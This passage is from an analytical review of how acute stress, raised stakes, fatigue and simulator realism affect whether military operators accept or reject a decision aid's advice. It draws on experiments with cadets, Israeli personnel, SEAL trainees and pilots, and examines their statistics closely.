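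When a missile alarm sounds and an aid labels an approaching contact "hostile", an operator who has rehearsed the situation and knows which two readings would contradict the label may check them faster. An operator who does not know where to look may accept the label because it is the only answer available. If stress cut misuse by 15 percentage points in half of a group and raised it by 15 in the other half, the average would not change. Large effects in both directions could therefore occur despite a null result like the one at the Naval Postgraduate School, although its published results do not show that this happened there.

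Drone research also suggests that harder tasks do not necessarily cause more distress. *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) cites an experiment in which a less manoeuvrable drone raised operators' workload and worsened their performance but did not increase their distress. Lin interprets this to mean that distress may depend on whether people think they can manage the demands. In Lin's own drone simulation, people with more video-game experience felt less distress and performed better. Differences between men and women disappeared once the analysis accounted for gaming experience, which is another reason to be cautious about the men-only results from the Naval Postgraduate School.

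Physical reactions to stress differ between people too. In *To trust, or not to trust?*, stressed participants trusted other people less on average in a money-sharing game, but those with stronger physical reactions trusted more. People may respond differently to software than to a human partner. Among 25 soldiers in *Psychological, physical, and cognitive factors that influence tactical performance*, those who tended to cope by accepting a problem were better at recognising targets in virtual reality, and those who tended towards denial were worse. The study compared many traits in few soldiers, so some of these links probably arose by chance.

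Like compensatory control, appraisal can explain almost any result after the fact. To guard against this, testers can ask operators, just before they use the aid, how demanding they expect the task to be and how well they think they can cope. They can then test whether the answers predict who accepts the planted errors. The aid may affect these answers, because operators who consider it dependable may expect it to help them cope, while those who have seen it fail may expect monitoring it to add to the task.

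Rehearsal may matter as much as appraisal. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-practised checklist steps, but communicated less well, remembered less of the case and received lower ratings for overall performance. If checking an aid's advice is like a checklist step, operators who have drilled it may keep doing it under stress. They could still forget what they found or fail to tell the rest of the team, so a trial should also test what operators remember and pass on.

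## Can a simulated decision be made to feel as if lives depend on it?

Experimenters can make participants slow down and try harder by describing a simulated decision as a matter of life and death, or by putting participants' pay at risk. Nobody has shown that people then use an aid's advice as they would if a mistake could really kill someone. Few experiments have deliberately raised the stakes, and their results differ. In one, people accepted more of an AI's wrong advice. In another, military personnel became more reluctant to approve strikes that software had recommended.

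High-consequence framing means presenting a simulated decision so that the operator treats its outcome as grave. This is different from causing acute stress. Someone waiting for an electric shock may be afraid for themselves but not care about the figures on the screen. If they instead read that a wrong answer would kill a child, they may decide very carefully without their pulse rising.

### Describing stakes and imposing them

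Experimenters can describe stakes by telling or showing participants what would happen to the people in the story. They can also impose stakes by giving participants something real to gain or lose.

A written briefing is the cheapest way to describe stakes, and its wording determines which mistakes seem serious. In the Australian experiment that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken et al. report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, cadets read that they were gunners covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The area was hostile, civilians there carried weapons, and the gunner sat in a protected shelter 500 metres away. Holding fire could lead to a colleague's death and firing could kill a civilian, but the gunner was in no danger. If the briefing had left out the colleagues, only firing would have seemed dangerous, and cadets would probably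 have fired less often whatever the aid recommended.

Showing pictures of the damage after each choice, as the Brussels drone-strike experiments did, ties the consequences to a particular decision. But the pictures can also act as feedback on the aid's accuracy. A participant who follows the aid and then sees dead civilians may trust it less next time because it was wrong, not because the deaths felt real. To separate these effects, a tester could give another group the same information in a line of text.

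Virtual reality puts the participant inside the scene, which may make the people in it seem more present. It makes the stakes more vivid, but the participant has no more to lose than they would at a laptop. If the real operator would sit at a console with a flat screen, a headset also makes the trial less like the job.

Making participants justify their decisions to a superior gives them a real stake, because their reputations may suffer. This is attractive for military trials because operators in war face the same stake. Its effect probably depends on what operators expect the superior to ask. Those who expect to be asked why they overruled the aid have a reason to follow it, while those who expect to be asked how they checked its advice have a reason to check. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) cites a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which the pressure of responsibility made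 business managers use algorithmic advice less appropriately, although the managers only reported what they would do.

Money is the easiest stake to impose and vary. Haduong and Smith note that people feel more pressure when they can lose a bonus than when they can earn one, so experimenters often promise a sum and deduct from it for each error. But losing a few pounds is very different from causing a death, and a participant can reasonably decide the bonus is not worth the effort of checking.

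### Experiments that put pay at risk

An experiment has to compare at least two levels of stakes to show that stakes have an effect. Johnson (2025), in an unrelated paper also called *Raising the Stakes*, did this with 52 people recruited online. They looked at 40 "X-rays" of creatures built from blocks and decided whether each creature had an invented bone disease, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong on 12 of the 40.

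| | Low stakes (24 people) | Raised stakes (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the disease | Mild, with low-risk treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive treatment |
| Bonus at risk | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed to keep the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Importance of the task (median, 1–5) | 5 | 5 |
| Trust in the AI (median) | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice (median) | 61% | 67% |
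| Right first answers kept despite wrong advice (median) | 42% | 33% |

Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more accurate and less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. People in the higher-stakes group took longer over each decision but were no more accurate, and their misuse rate (which Johnson calls "overreliance") was significantly higher. The disuse rate did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in the last row of the table is in the same direction as the difference in misuse rate, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

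The extra time also seems to have been less useful. In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a decision were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed, with each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripling the odds. Johnson writes that under raised stakes, longer deliberation was increasingly associated with following the AI even when it was wrong. However, the published odds ratios suggest that time made almost no difference in the raised-stakes group, since multiplying the ratio for time (3.09) by the ratio for its interaction with stakes (0.32) gives 0.99.

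Johnson suggests that people found their own judgements hard to verify and deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility. That is plausible, but the two groups differed in the story, the size of the bonus and the accuracy they had to reach, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. A target of 90% may have discouraged people who doubted they could reach it. Testing the grave story with the small bonus, and the mild story with the large one, would help to separate these effects.

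Haduong and Smith created stakes with money, without a story about grave consequences. In the first version of their paper, they analysed data from 85 online workers who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was wrong about half the time. One group received fixed pay. The other could earn a bonus of up to $2 on half of the reviews, losing 80 cents per error, and up to $1 on the rest, losing 10 cents per error.

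On the reviews with the larger penalty, people switched to the AI's correct advice more often than the fixed-pay group did and resisted its wrong advice about equally often. With the smaller penalty, they resisted wrong advice less often. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties, about the same as tossing a coin, so any improvement in how people used the advice did not lead to noticeably better decisions. The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making.

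The revised version, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, is the hotel-review study mentioned earlier in connection with deadlines, and its conclusion is less favourable. People who could lose pay spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but overall they used the advice less appropriately. The effect also depended on the type of explanation that came with the advice. When the explanation highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction, the threat of losing pay made people better at accepting correct advice. When the explanation was written in sentences, the threat made them worse at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice.

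Both research groups found that people spent more time when they had more to lose, but neither found that the extra time clearly improved their decisions. The incentive in the Naval Postgraduate School experiment also did not significantly change reliance in the full sample. All of these sums were small, though, so a tester cannot assume that a much larger loss would have the same effect.

### Collateral damage and Israeli military personnel

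*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is by far the largest experimental study of stakes in a military setting. The researchers reconstructed the interface of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to follow software, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

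Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision aid. The gap was widest when the expected harm to civilians was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that this challenges legal scholars who assume people will approve an AI's targets without scrutiny, but warns that the finding comes from a single study with clear limitations.

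The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* calls the project an experimental survey with simulated scenarios, so the researchers described the stakes but did not impose them. Describing more civilian harm may make a decision feel more serious, but it also changes which decision is right, because a strike that would kill many civilians needs a stronger justification.

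The gap between human and software intelligence could therefore widen without any change in feeling. Suppose an officer approves a strike when

*p* × *V* > *H*

where *p* is the chance that the target is genuine, *V* is the military value of hitting a genuine target, and *H* is the weight the officer gives to the expected civilian harm. The officer believes that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 80%, and a genuine target is worth 10 units. The expected value is then 9 for the analyst's target and 8 for the software's. If the civilian harm counts as 2 units, the officer approves both strikes. If it counts as 8.5, the officer approves only the analyst's. The officer distrusts the software to the same degree in both cases, and could do this arithmetic without imagining a single casualty.

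The finding is still useful, because real officers have to make the same comparison. But it doesn't show that participants felt lives were at stake. The approval rate also doesn't show whether their caution was wise, unless it is reported separately for right and wrong targets.

Johnson's design avoids part of this problem. The grave version of the disease made a missed diagnosis worse, but its invasive treatment made a false alarm worse too, so the story gave people no obvious reason to prefer one answer over the other.

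### Experiments that held the stakes fixed

Many experiments on lethal decisions give all their participants the same story. They can show how people treat advice within that story, but not whether a graver or milder story would have changed their behaviour.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reminded participants that errors could lead to the suffering and death of children. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants tried to recall the symbol, heard a robot's opinion, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

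The robot was guessing, but participants reversed 61.9% of their decisions about whether to kill when it disagreed. Accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in this experiment. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people abandoned about 53% of their correct identifications when the robot disputed them, and about 72% of their incorrect ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong.

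Participants said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously, and their behaviour gives some support to this. Those who had first identified an ally were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified an enemy, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to simulate killing. If so, people can take a simulated death seriously and still follow worthless advice. The researchers did not run the same memory task with a harmless story, such as sorting parcels, so it is unclear whether the reminder about children affected how often people followed the robot.

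The Australian experiment also used a lethal scenario but produced a very different result. In it, 81 officer cadets each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person held a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish. Some clips carried labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks people and objects in video. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues write in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that they used Athena AI itself, whereas Dobos and colleagues write that the labels imitated it. Either way, the researchers controlled which labels were wrong.

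The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they ran a second round with darker, blurrier footage, and again found no significant effect. But the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. For one blurred scene, the statistical model predicted correct decisions 87% of the time with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even this gap was not significant.

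The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong half the time. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate, but its listeners could check its opinion only against a fading memory, and they never found out when it was wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a survey experiment run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right only half the time, and in most rounds the cadets could change their answer. The stakes were low, since the cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were correct.

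After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that a wrong recommendation from the AI led cadets to change their answer to match it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Misuse rates would be higher, because they would also count people who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

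Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials. This may not indicate heavy disuse, because the count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it probably covers nearly all of them, not just those where the cadet initially disagreed.

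The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain why cadets followed less wrong advice, but cadets may also have tried harder. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback, cadets averaged 77% correct and the public averaged 52%, barely better than guessing. Many in the public may not have understood the task or cared about it. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for part of this difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of effort. The comparison between cadets and the public therefore cannot substitute for one between high and low stakes.

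These experiments suggest that people's reliance on advice depends more on what they can see for themselves than on how grave the story sounds. Holbrook's participants could not check the robot's opinion and often followed it. Both groups of cadets could usually look at the evidence, and they either rarely followed wrong advice or showed no clear response to it. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that access to evidence explains the results, but a lethal story was clearly not enough to produce one particular pattern of reliance.

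### Participants know that nobody will die

The main objection to all these methods is that participants know the deaths are not real. In a survey, no enemy escapes if they refuse a strike and nobody dies if they approve one, so they can choose whichever answer makes them look responsible. A commenter on Schneier's post made a similar objection, asking whether the Israeli personnel had behaved differently because researchers were watching. The commenter contrasted their caution with reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli targeting aid, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The contrast is therefore not solid evidence that the experiment's results were misleading, but the objection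 doesn't depend on it.

Defenders of simulation can reply that people become absorbed in events they know are invented, and that testers can measure how involved they feel. The easiest way is to ask them, but the answers are hard to interpret. Johnson's two groups both gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, although they behaved differently. With everyone near the top of the scale, a difference in how important the task felt could hardly have shown up. People who have just read about dying children may also feel obliged to say they took the task seriously.

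Asking participants whether a scenario was realistic is a poor way to find out whether they felt that lives were at stake, because a scene can look realistic without seeming to matter. More than half of the Australian cadets found the scenes completely or mostly realistic, yet some felt no urgency, and others noticed that the same actors kept reappearing.

Written explanations may reveal more. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral dilemmas, participants advised by a robot or a human weighed the number of lives saved against moral rules, which suggests that they treated the dilemmas as moral problems. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, but few people would admit to doing so, and some may not notice it. Their explanations are therefore better evidence of involvement in the dilemmas than of how much they relied on the robot.

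Behaviour is harder to fake, since participants may not know what the tester is looking for. Longer decision times under raised stakes show that people responded to the framing, and a reluctance to reverse "ally" judgements suggests they cared which kind of mistake they made. But testers can easily misread such signs, as the Australian results illustrate. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that with clear footage, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. They conclude that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger.

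Those percentages do not fit the rest of the data. For a wrongly labelled person in uniform, the statistical model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision if the person held a rifle and only 32% if the person held a camera. The percentages fit if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were correct. On that reading, if half of the clips showed a weapon, as the design implies, the cadets shot about 94% of the armed people and about 42% of the unarmed ones.

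On this reading, the cadets fired readily, so their apparent hesitation is no longer evidence that they felt the seriousness of killing. Firing readily does not prove they were careless, because the camera had an unusual shape and the briefing had made them responsible for their colleagues' lives.

The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. Measurements of involvement can identify participants who are not trying, and a difference in results between two framings can show that people responded to the stakes even though they knew nobody would die. But none of these experiments shows that the response was as strong as it would be in war, because none has comparable measurements from operators making real strike decisions.

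Making a simulated decision feel graver does not always make it more realistic. An officer who approves targets on a screen every day for weeks may feel less about each one than a cadet who has just read a reminder about children. Real stakes also affect people differently. The crew of the Gettysburg relied too much on the ship's systems. But in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

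Testers can still measure how much a trial's results depend on how the stakes are framed. They could give similar operators the same evidence and the same planted errors under two or three levels of stakes, such as a routine exercise, a grave story, and a grave story followed by questioning from a commander. If the misuse rate barely changes, even though other measurements show that operators took the graver versions more seriously, there is less reason to fear a sharp change in war. If it rises or falls sharply between levels, the rate from any single version is a poor forecast of what operators will do when the targets are real.

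## How close can simulated pressure come to combat?

Military survival and selection courses come closer to combat than any laboratory does. They can leave people so exhausted and frightened that they fail simple tests of attention and memory. Researchers have used these courses to study attention, memory and hormones, but apparently not how people respond to an aid's advice. Aids are easier to test in a simulator, but while some people respond physically much as they do in the real job, others are hardly more aroused than at rest.

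### Looking real and feeling real

A trial has physical realism when its equipment and surroundings match those of the real job, including the screens, radio chatter and dim light. It has psychological realism when operators think, feel and act as they would in war. A trial can have either without the other. For example, a sailor can be bored in an exact copy of a warship's combat information center, and a cadet at a cheap laptop may feel stressed because an instructor is about to fail them.

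In a trial of a decision aid, psychological realism matters more than physical realism. Physical realism affects reliance on the aid mainly by determining what operators can check. If the display leaves out the raw radar track, for example, operators cannot use it to catch a wrong label. Once the evidence is on the screen, reliance depends more on the operators' state of mind, including how much effort checking seems to take and how bad they think a mistake would be.

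Psychological realism is much harder to demonstrate than physical realism. Testers can compare a mock-up with the real room item by item, but to show psychological realism they would have to compare operators' behaviour in the trial with their behaviour in combat, which hardly anybody has measured. The best available substitutes for combat are punishing or dangerous activities that researchers can still study, such as survival courses and live flying.

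### What survival and selection courses do to people

Hell Week is the hardest week of basic training for the US Navy's SEALs, a special operations force. Trainees run, swim and paddle around the clock with very little sleep. In *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997) tested 68 trainees before Hell Week and again about 73 hours into it. In a test of visual watch-keeping, they noticed 90% of the signals before Hell Week but only 53% during it. Their false alarms nearly tripled, then roughly tripled again when they repeated the test later that night or the next morning. In a short-term memory task, they gave 16% fewer correct answers and took 42% longer.

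They had particular trouble answering in time. In a test where they had to press one of four keys, the number of missed time limits rose at least twentyfold, though from a small base.

The following table sets these results, and some from a Swedish survival course described below, beside laboratory figures from earlier sections.

| | Laboratory experiments | Military courses |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | 20 to 24 hours awake | About 73 hours with very little sleep (Hell Week) |
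| Detecting targets or signals | 79% rested, 78% tired (Navy sonar operators) | 90% before, 53% during (Hell Week) |
| Average response time | 293 ms rested, 309 ms tired (Berlin students) | 0.9 s before, 1.2 s during (Hell Week) |
| Cortisol | 60–80% higher after the Trier test, usually settling within about an hour | Several times the expected level in one group, and raised for most of a day (Swedish mock captivity) |

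The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Watching for occasional signals is dull, and lost sleep harms performance most on dull tasks, whereas the sonar operators were doing a job they had trained for. Still, the gap is so large that performance after a night awake in a laboratory seems a poor guide to performance on the third night of a battle.

The Hell Week averages probably understate the damage. Three in four trainees had taken caffeine about an hour before the first test as part of the experiment, and the larger doses improved vigilance. Some of the trainees who were coping worst had probably quit before that test, since more people drop out in Hell Week than in any other week of the course.

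Realistic conditions also make data harder to collect. Tharion and colleagues had trainees wear monitors that sounded tones for them to answer during a meal and a 12-mile paddle. Twelve monitors recorded nothing, and fewer than half were still working three and a half hours after the trainees took pills, most likely because the monitors had gone under water.

Survival courses, which prepare people for capture and usually include mock captivity with hostile interrogations, add fear. Morgan, Doran and colleagues (2006), in *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers*, randomly assigned 184 special operations personnel to take a drawing test before, during or after the stressful part of such a course. Participants copied a complicated figure and then redrew it from memory. Those tested during the stress copied the figure piecemeal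 and remembered it poorly, while those tested before or after it performed normally. An operator who read a tactical display piecemeal might look at every reading without noticing that together they contradicted the aid's label.

If the impairment fades as soon as the threat ends, testers who frighten operators first and test them at a console afterwards will miss it. A Swedish evaluation supports this concern. In *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022) tested 53 trainees' reaction times before and immediately after a 24-hour mock captivity and found no significant change. During the exercise, however, one soldier got stuck for more than 45 minutes in a scenario that usually took less than ten, even though the instructors were giving hints.

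Other evidence suggests that some effects last longer. In *High-intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases, and impairs working memory*, Taverniers, Van Ruysseveldt and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 27 candidates for the Belgian Special Forces to a mock prisoner-of-war exercise or a control group. The stressed group had worse memory immediately afterwards, though memory tests may be more sensitive than reaction-time tests. *Catecholaminergic Adaptation to Extreme Military Stress*, which reviews earlier survival-school research, reports that noradrenaline and related hormones had only partly returned to normal even after 24 to 36 hours. Testers who want to compare the same people with and without severe stress therefore need to leave more than a day between sessions.

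People also misidentify others they met under this kind of stress. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource Study Finds High Risk of Error in Eyewitness Identification* summarises an experiment in which 509 Navy and Marine officers tried to pick their interrogators or guards from a line-up a day after meeting them. After high stress, 30% were right, compared with 62% after low stress. When they saw photographs one at a time instead, the figures were 49% and 76%. Failing to remember a face seen in person is different from misreading a radar contact, but an operator who has to recall which of several contacts was the friendly one also depends on memory formed under stress.

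An experiment on misleading information by Morgan (2013) is the closest these courses come to a test of reliance. Morgan argues that laboratory simulations lack the personal threat of a life-threatening event. In the experiment, more than 800 military personnel went through mock captivity, and some then received false information about it. In some conditions, over half of those who saw a misleading photograph later identified the wrong person as their interrogator. Accepting a false suggestion resembles accepting an aid's wrong label. But everybody had been through the stress, so the experiment cannot show whether stress made them more suggestible, and the photograph contained no recommendation that they could check.

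A strong bodily response doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a study of 44 soldiers on a survival course in which those with a larger cortisol response tended to get higher scores from instructors for their performance under interrogation (a correlation of 0.45). Testers therefore can't assume that operators with high cortisol are more likely to miss planted errors.

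Cortisol also responds to some kinds of pressure more than others. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) combined the results of many laboratory studies and found that cortisol rose most when people could not control the outcome and others could judge them. During mock captivity on a survival course, prisoners have little control and instructors watch them. An operator defending a ship has weapons and some control, so the course could raise cortisol more than a real engagement would. Matching hormone levels are therefore not enough to show that two situations feel alike.

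### Why the effects of single stressors do not add up

Combat combines lost sleep, heat, hunger and fear, while most experiments on reliance vary one thing at a time. The Berlin students who supervised a life-support system before dawn were tired, but they were safe and had plenty of time. The officers in the Brussels drone-strike experiments were hurried but had not been kept awake. Adding these separate results together can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of combat.

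The earlier deadline model shows one reason. Its misuse rate depends on how many recommendations operators accept unread and how accurately they judge the rest. The figures below are invented, on the assumption that a tired operator with enough time checks more often, as the Berlin students did, and that a deadline makes this impossible.

| | Accepted unread | Accuracy of own judgement | Misuse rate |
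|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, no deadline | 30% | 80% | 44% |
| Tired, no deadline | 10% | 80% | 28% |
| Rested, deadline | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Tired, deadline | 70% | 70% | 79% |

Tiredness alone lowers the misuse rate by 16 percentage points, and the deadline alone raises it by 24. Adding both effects to the starting rate gives 52% for a tired, hurried operator, but the model gives 79%. An experimenter who tested each stressor only on its own would conclude that tiredness protects people from the aid's errors, but under a deadline tiredness raises the misuse rate.

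Stressors can also offset each other. After a night awake, a frightened operator may be more alert than a safe one, at least for a while. Heat might make the same operator drowsier, and hunger might make them more irritable without changing how they read a screen. These combined effects can't be predicted from the separate ones, because each stressor can change how a person copes with the others.

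The Swedish mock captivity is one of the few studies to examine fatigue and fear together. Wisén and colleagues compared 20 trainees who had spent the previous 48 hours on demanding exercises, with little sleep or food, with 23 who arrived rested and fed. The tired group had higher cortisol during captivity. The researchers suggest that exhausting people beforehand might increase the effect of a milder stressor.

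Their figures do not really support this. The tired group already had nearly twice as much cortisol as the rested group on an ordinary day of lectures the week before captivity. During captivity, total cortisol (the area under a curve of cortisol over time) rose by an average of 8.7 units in the tired group and 13.4 in the rested group. If anything, captivity added less cortisol when people were exhausted. But the trainees in each group came from different courses and differed in age, so this is weak evidence for either view.

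A course like this cannot show how its stressors combine, because every participant faces nearly all of them. Researchers would have to test people with no stressors, with each stressor alone, and with every combination. Two stressors need four conditions, and four stressors need 16. With 20 different operators in each condition, the four-stressor experiment would need 320 people. Experimenters understandably prefer to vary one stressor, but their results then describe a situation that operators in war seldom face.

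### The same people in a simulator and in real life

Pilots provide the most direct comparisons, since they can fly the same mission in a simulator and in the air. Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues (2021) tested 12 experienced Spanish Air Force pilots this way in *Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots*. Each pilot flew a 45-minute mission in an F-5 jet and in a simulator on consecutive days, in random order. The mission included air combat and an attack on a ground target.

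The pilots' heart rate averaged 94 beats per minute in the jet and 71 in the simulated attack, about one beat above their resting average of 70. But a turning fighter also subjects its pilot to strong G-forces, which make the heart work harder. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of danger, so it cannot show how much of the gap between jet and simulator reflects a failure of psychological realism.

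The anxiety questionnaires show little difference between real and simulated flights. Fuentes-García and colleagues write that pilots were more anxious before the real flight, perhaps because of the risk and responsibility. Yet their published averages for anxious thoughts were 6.9 before the real flight and 7.0 before the simulated one. Anxiety then fell by about the same amount after both, although only the fall after the real flight was statistically significant. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a review, states that real flights cause more anxiety than matched simulator flights. The figures from Fuentes-García and colleagues are a poor basis for that claim, although with only 12 pilots, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

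Other pilots have responded much more strongly to a simulator. *A comparative study of psychophysiological reactions during simulator and real flight* measured people taking selection tests in a simulator and in the air, and their heart and breathing rates changed in similar ways in both. They wanted to pass, so the simulator test had real consequences for them, whereas the Spanish pilots apparently had nothing to lose in theirs. This difference could explain much of the contrast, although the two groups also did different tasks and probably had different levels of experience. If it does, giving operators something real to lose may make a trial more stressful than a better copy of the cockpit would.

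The cortisol results conflict. In the selection tests, cortisol rose only after the real flight, which the researchers attribute mainly to G-forces. But the review of fighter aviation describes research in which cortisol did not differ significantly between real and simulated combat missions.

Experience with the particular task also seems to affect how closely a simulator reproduces the arousal of real flight. Johannes and Rothe measured pilots' arousal during air-to-air refuelling, a delicate manoeuvre in which two aircraft connect in flight. Pilots who were new to refuelling this type of aircraft, though they had over 2,000 flight hours on others, scored 8.4 in the air and 7.1 in the simulator. Proficient pilots scored 8.5 in the air and 8.8 in the simulator. The simulator came close to the real manoeuvre only for the proficient pilots, so a trial with a mixed crew could be psychologically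 realistic for only some of its members.

Testers can also make the simulated mission harder. In *The Effect of Expertise during Simulated Flight Emergencies on the Autonomic Response*, simulated emergencies produced responses as strong as those of experienced pilots in real flight, and sometimes stronger. Only four pilots took part, and equally strong responses can have different causes. The pulse can rise in a simulated engine fire because the task is difficult and in real flight because of the danger. A hard task might make people hand more work to the aid, while danger might make them check it.

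Outside aviation, *Testosterone and cortisol responses to acute and prolonged stress during officer training* compared a group version of the Trier test with a military field exercise. Cortisol rose in both. Trainees with higher testosterone beforehand had smaller cortisol responses in the field exercise, but not in the Trier test. Two settings can therefore produce similar average responses even though different people respond most, so a trial that used the Trier test to find the operators most vulnerable to stress might pick the wrong ones.

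A better comparison should be possible for operators who sit at a console. They do the real job seated and without G-forces, so researchers could record their heart rates on a routine watch, on a watch in dangerous waters and in the shore trainer, with little physical difference between the three. Testers could also record how long operators looked at the evidence behind each recommendation, to compare behaviour as well as heart rate. None of the comparisons above measured reliance on an aid.

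### What no trial can reproduce

Simulations most obviously lack mortal danger. Participants in mock captivity may be very frightened, but they know that the guards are instructors from their own side. Wisén and colleagues note that trainees can reduce their stress by reminding themselves that it is just a training exercise. The review *Detecting and Predicting Pilot Mental Workload Using Heart Rate Variability* makes a similar point about simulators, where even a staged emergency carries no risk of collision or injury. In the early 1960s, US Army researchers avoided this problem by staging emergencies that soldiers believed were real, but testers today could not easily do the same.

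Danger matters more for some operators than for others. A ship's crew under missile attack may die if they reject a correct warning. An analyst who approves strikes from another continent is physically safe, so a quiet office reproduces that part of the job quite well. But a trial cannot give the analyst the knowledge of having killed people. It also cannot make either operator grieve for a friend who died that morning. That grief might make them readier to accept a "hostile" label, or more afraid of causing another family the same loss.

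Strain also accumulates over months, and the longest training courses reproduce some of this. US Army Ranger training lasts 61 days. In *Cognitive function and mood during acute cold stress after extended military training* (2009), researchers exposed 15 men to cold air for four hours immediately after they finished the course, and again after they had partly recovered. An equivalent trial of a decision aid would put operators at the console at the end of a long deployment and again after leave. They would have more practice the second time, so testers would need a comparison group that did both sessions rested.

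People also get used to a simulated threat when it is repeated. In the Swedish exercise, the rested group's cortisol returned to normal later in the day. A third group, trainee instructors who knew one another, had no overall rise in cortisol, although the researchers suspect a faulty reading in one of that group's samples.

People can get used to a simulation quickly. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 40 French military aircrew flew a fighter in virtual reality while judging target proposals presented as coming from AI-enabled drones. They flew for 15 minutes on one day and again 24 hours later. In between, 18 of them practised judging the proposals. Workload ratings fell from 14.4 to 13.2 in the group that did not practise and from 14.0 to 12.5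 in the group that did, and the researchers attribute both falls to habituation. Even those who had not practised answered about 0.8 seconds faster on the second day.

A tester who needs many planted errors may therefore run several sessions and find that only the first was stressful. Changing the scenario can help, but it also makes the sessions differ in difficulty. Habituation can be realistic, since crews get used to war too. But a crew that has survived thirty missile alarms has learned something about missiles and its own defences, while a participant on a fifth simulated alarm has mainly learned that simulated alarms have no consequences.

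Participants also know they are being tested, and this affects what they look for. In a two-hour trial of an air-defence aid, they can be fairly sure that an attack will come. If the aid is wrong on 8 of 40 recommendations, they soon learn to expect a mistake about every 15 minutes. In service, the same aid might be wrong once in 100 recommendations, on a watch in which nothing has happened for weeks. An operator who expects errors will probably catch a larger share of them than one who has stopped expecting any.

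### Incident reports and system logs

Real operations involve danger and accumulated strain that trials lack. After an incident, investigators can interview the crew, reconstruct what was on each screen and establish who had slept. Their reports can also describe combinations of circumstances that no experimenter would have thought to stage, such as the faulty identification system, returning jets and change of watch in the Gettysburg case.

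But investigators know the outcome. Once they know that a contact was friendly, the signs that it was friendly stand out, and they struggle to judge how visible those signs were among everything else the crew was seeing. Witnesses know the outcome too, and the survival-school experiments suggest that their memories may be poor.

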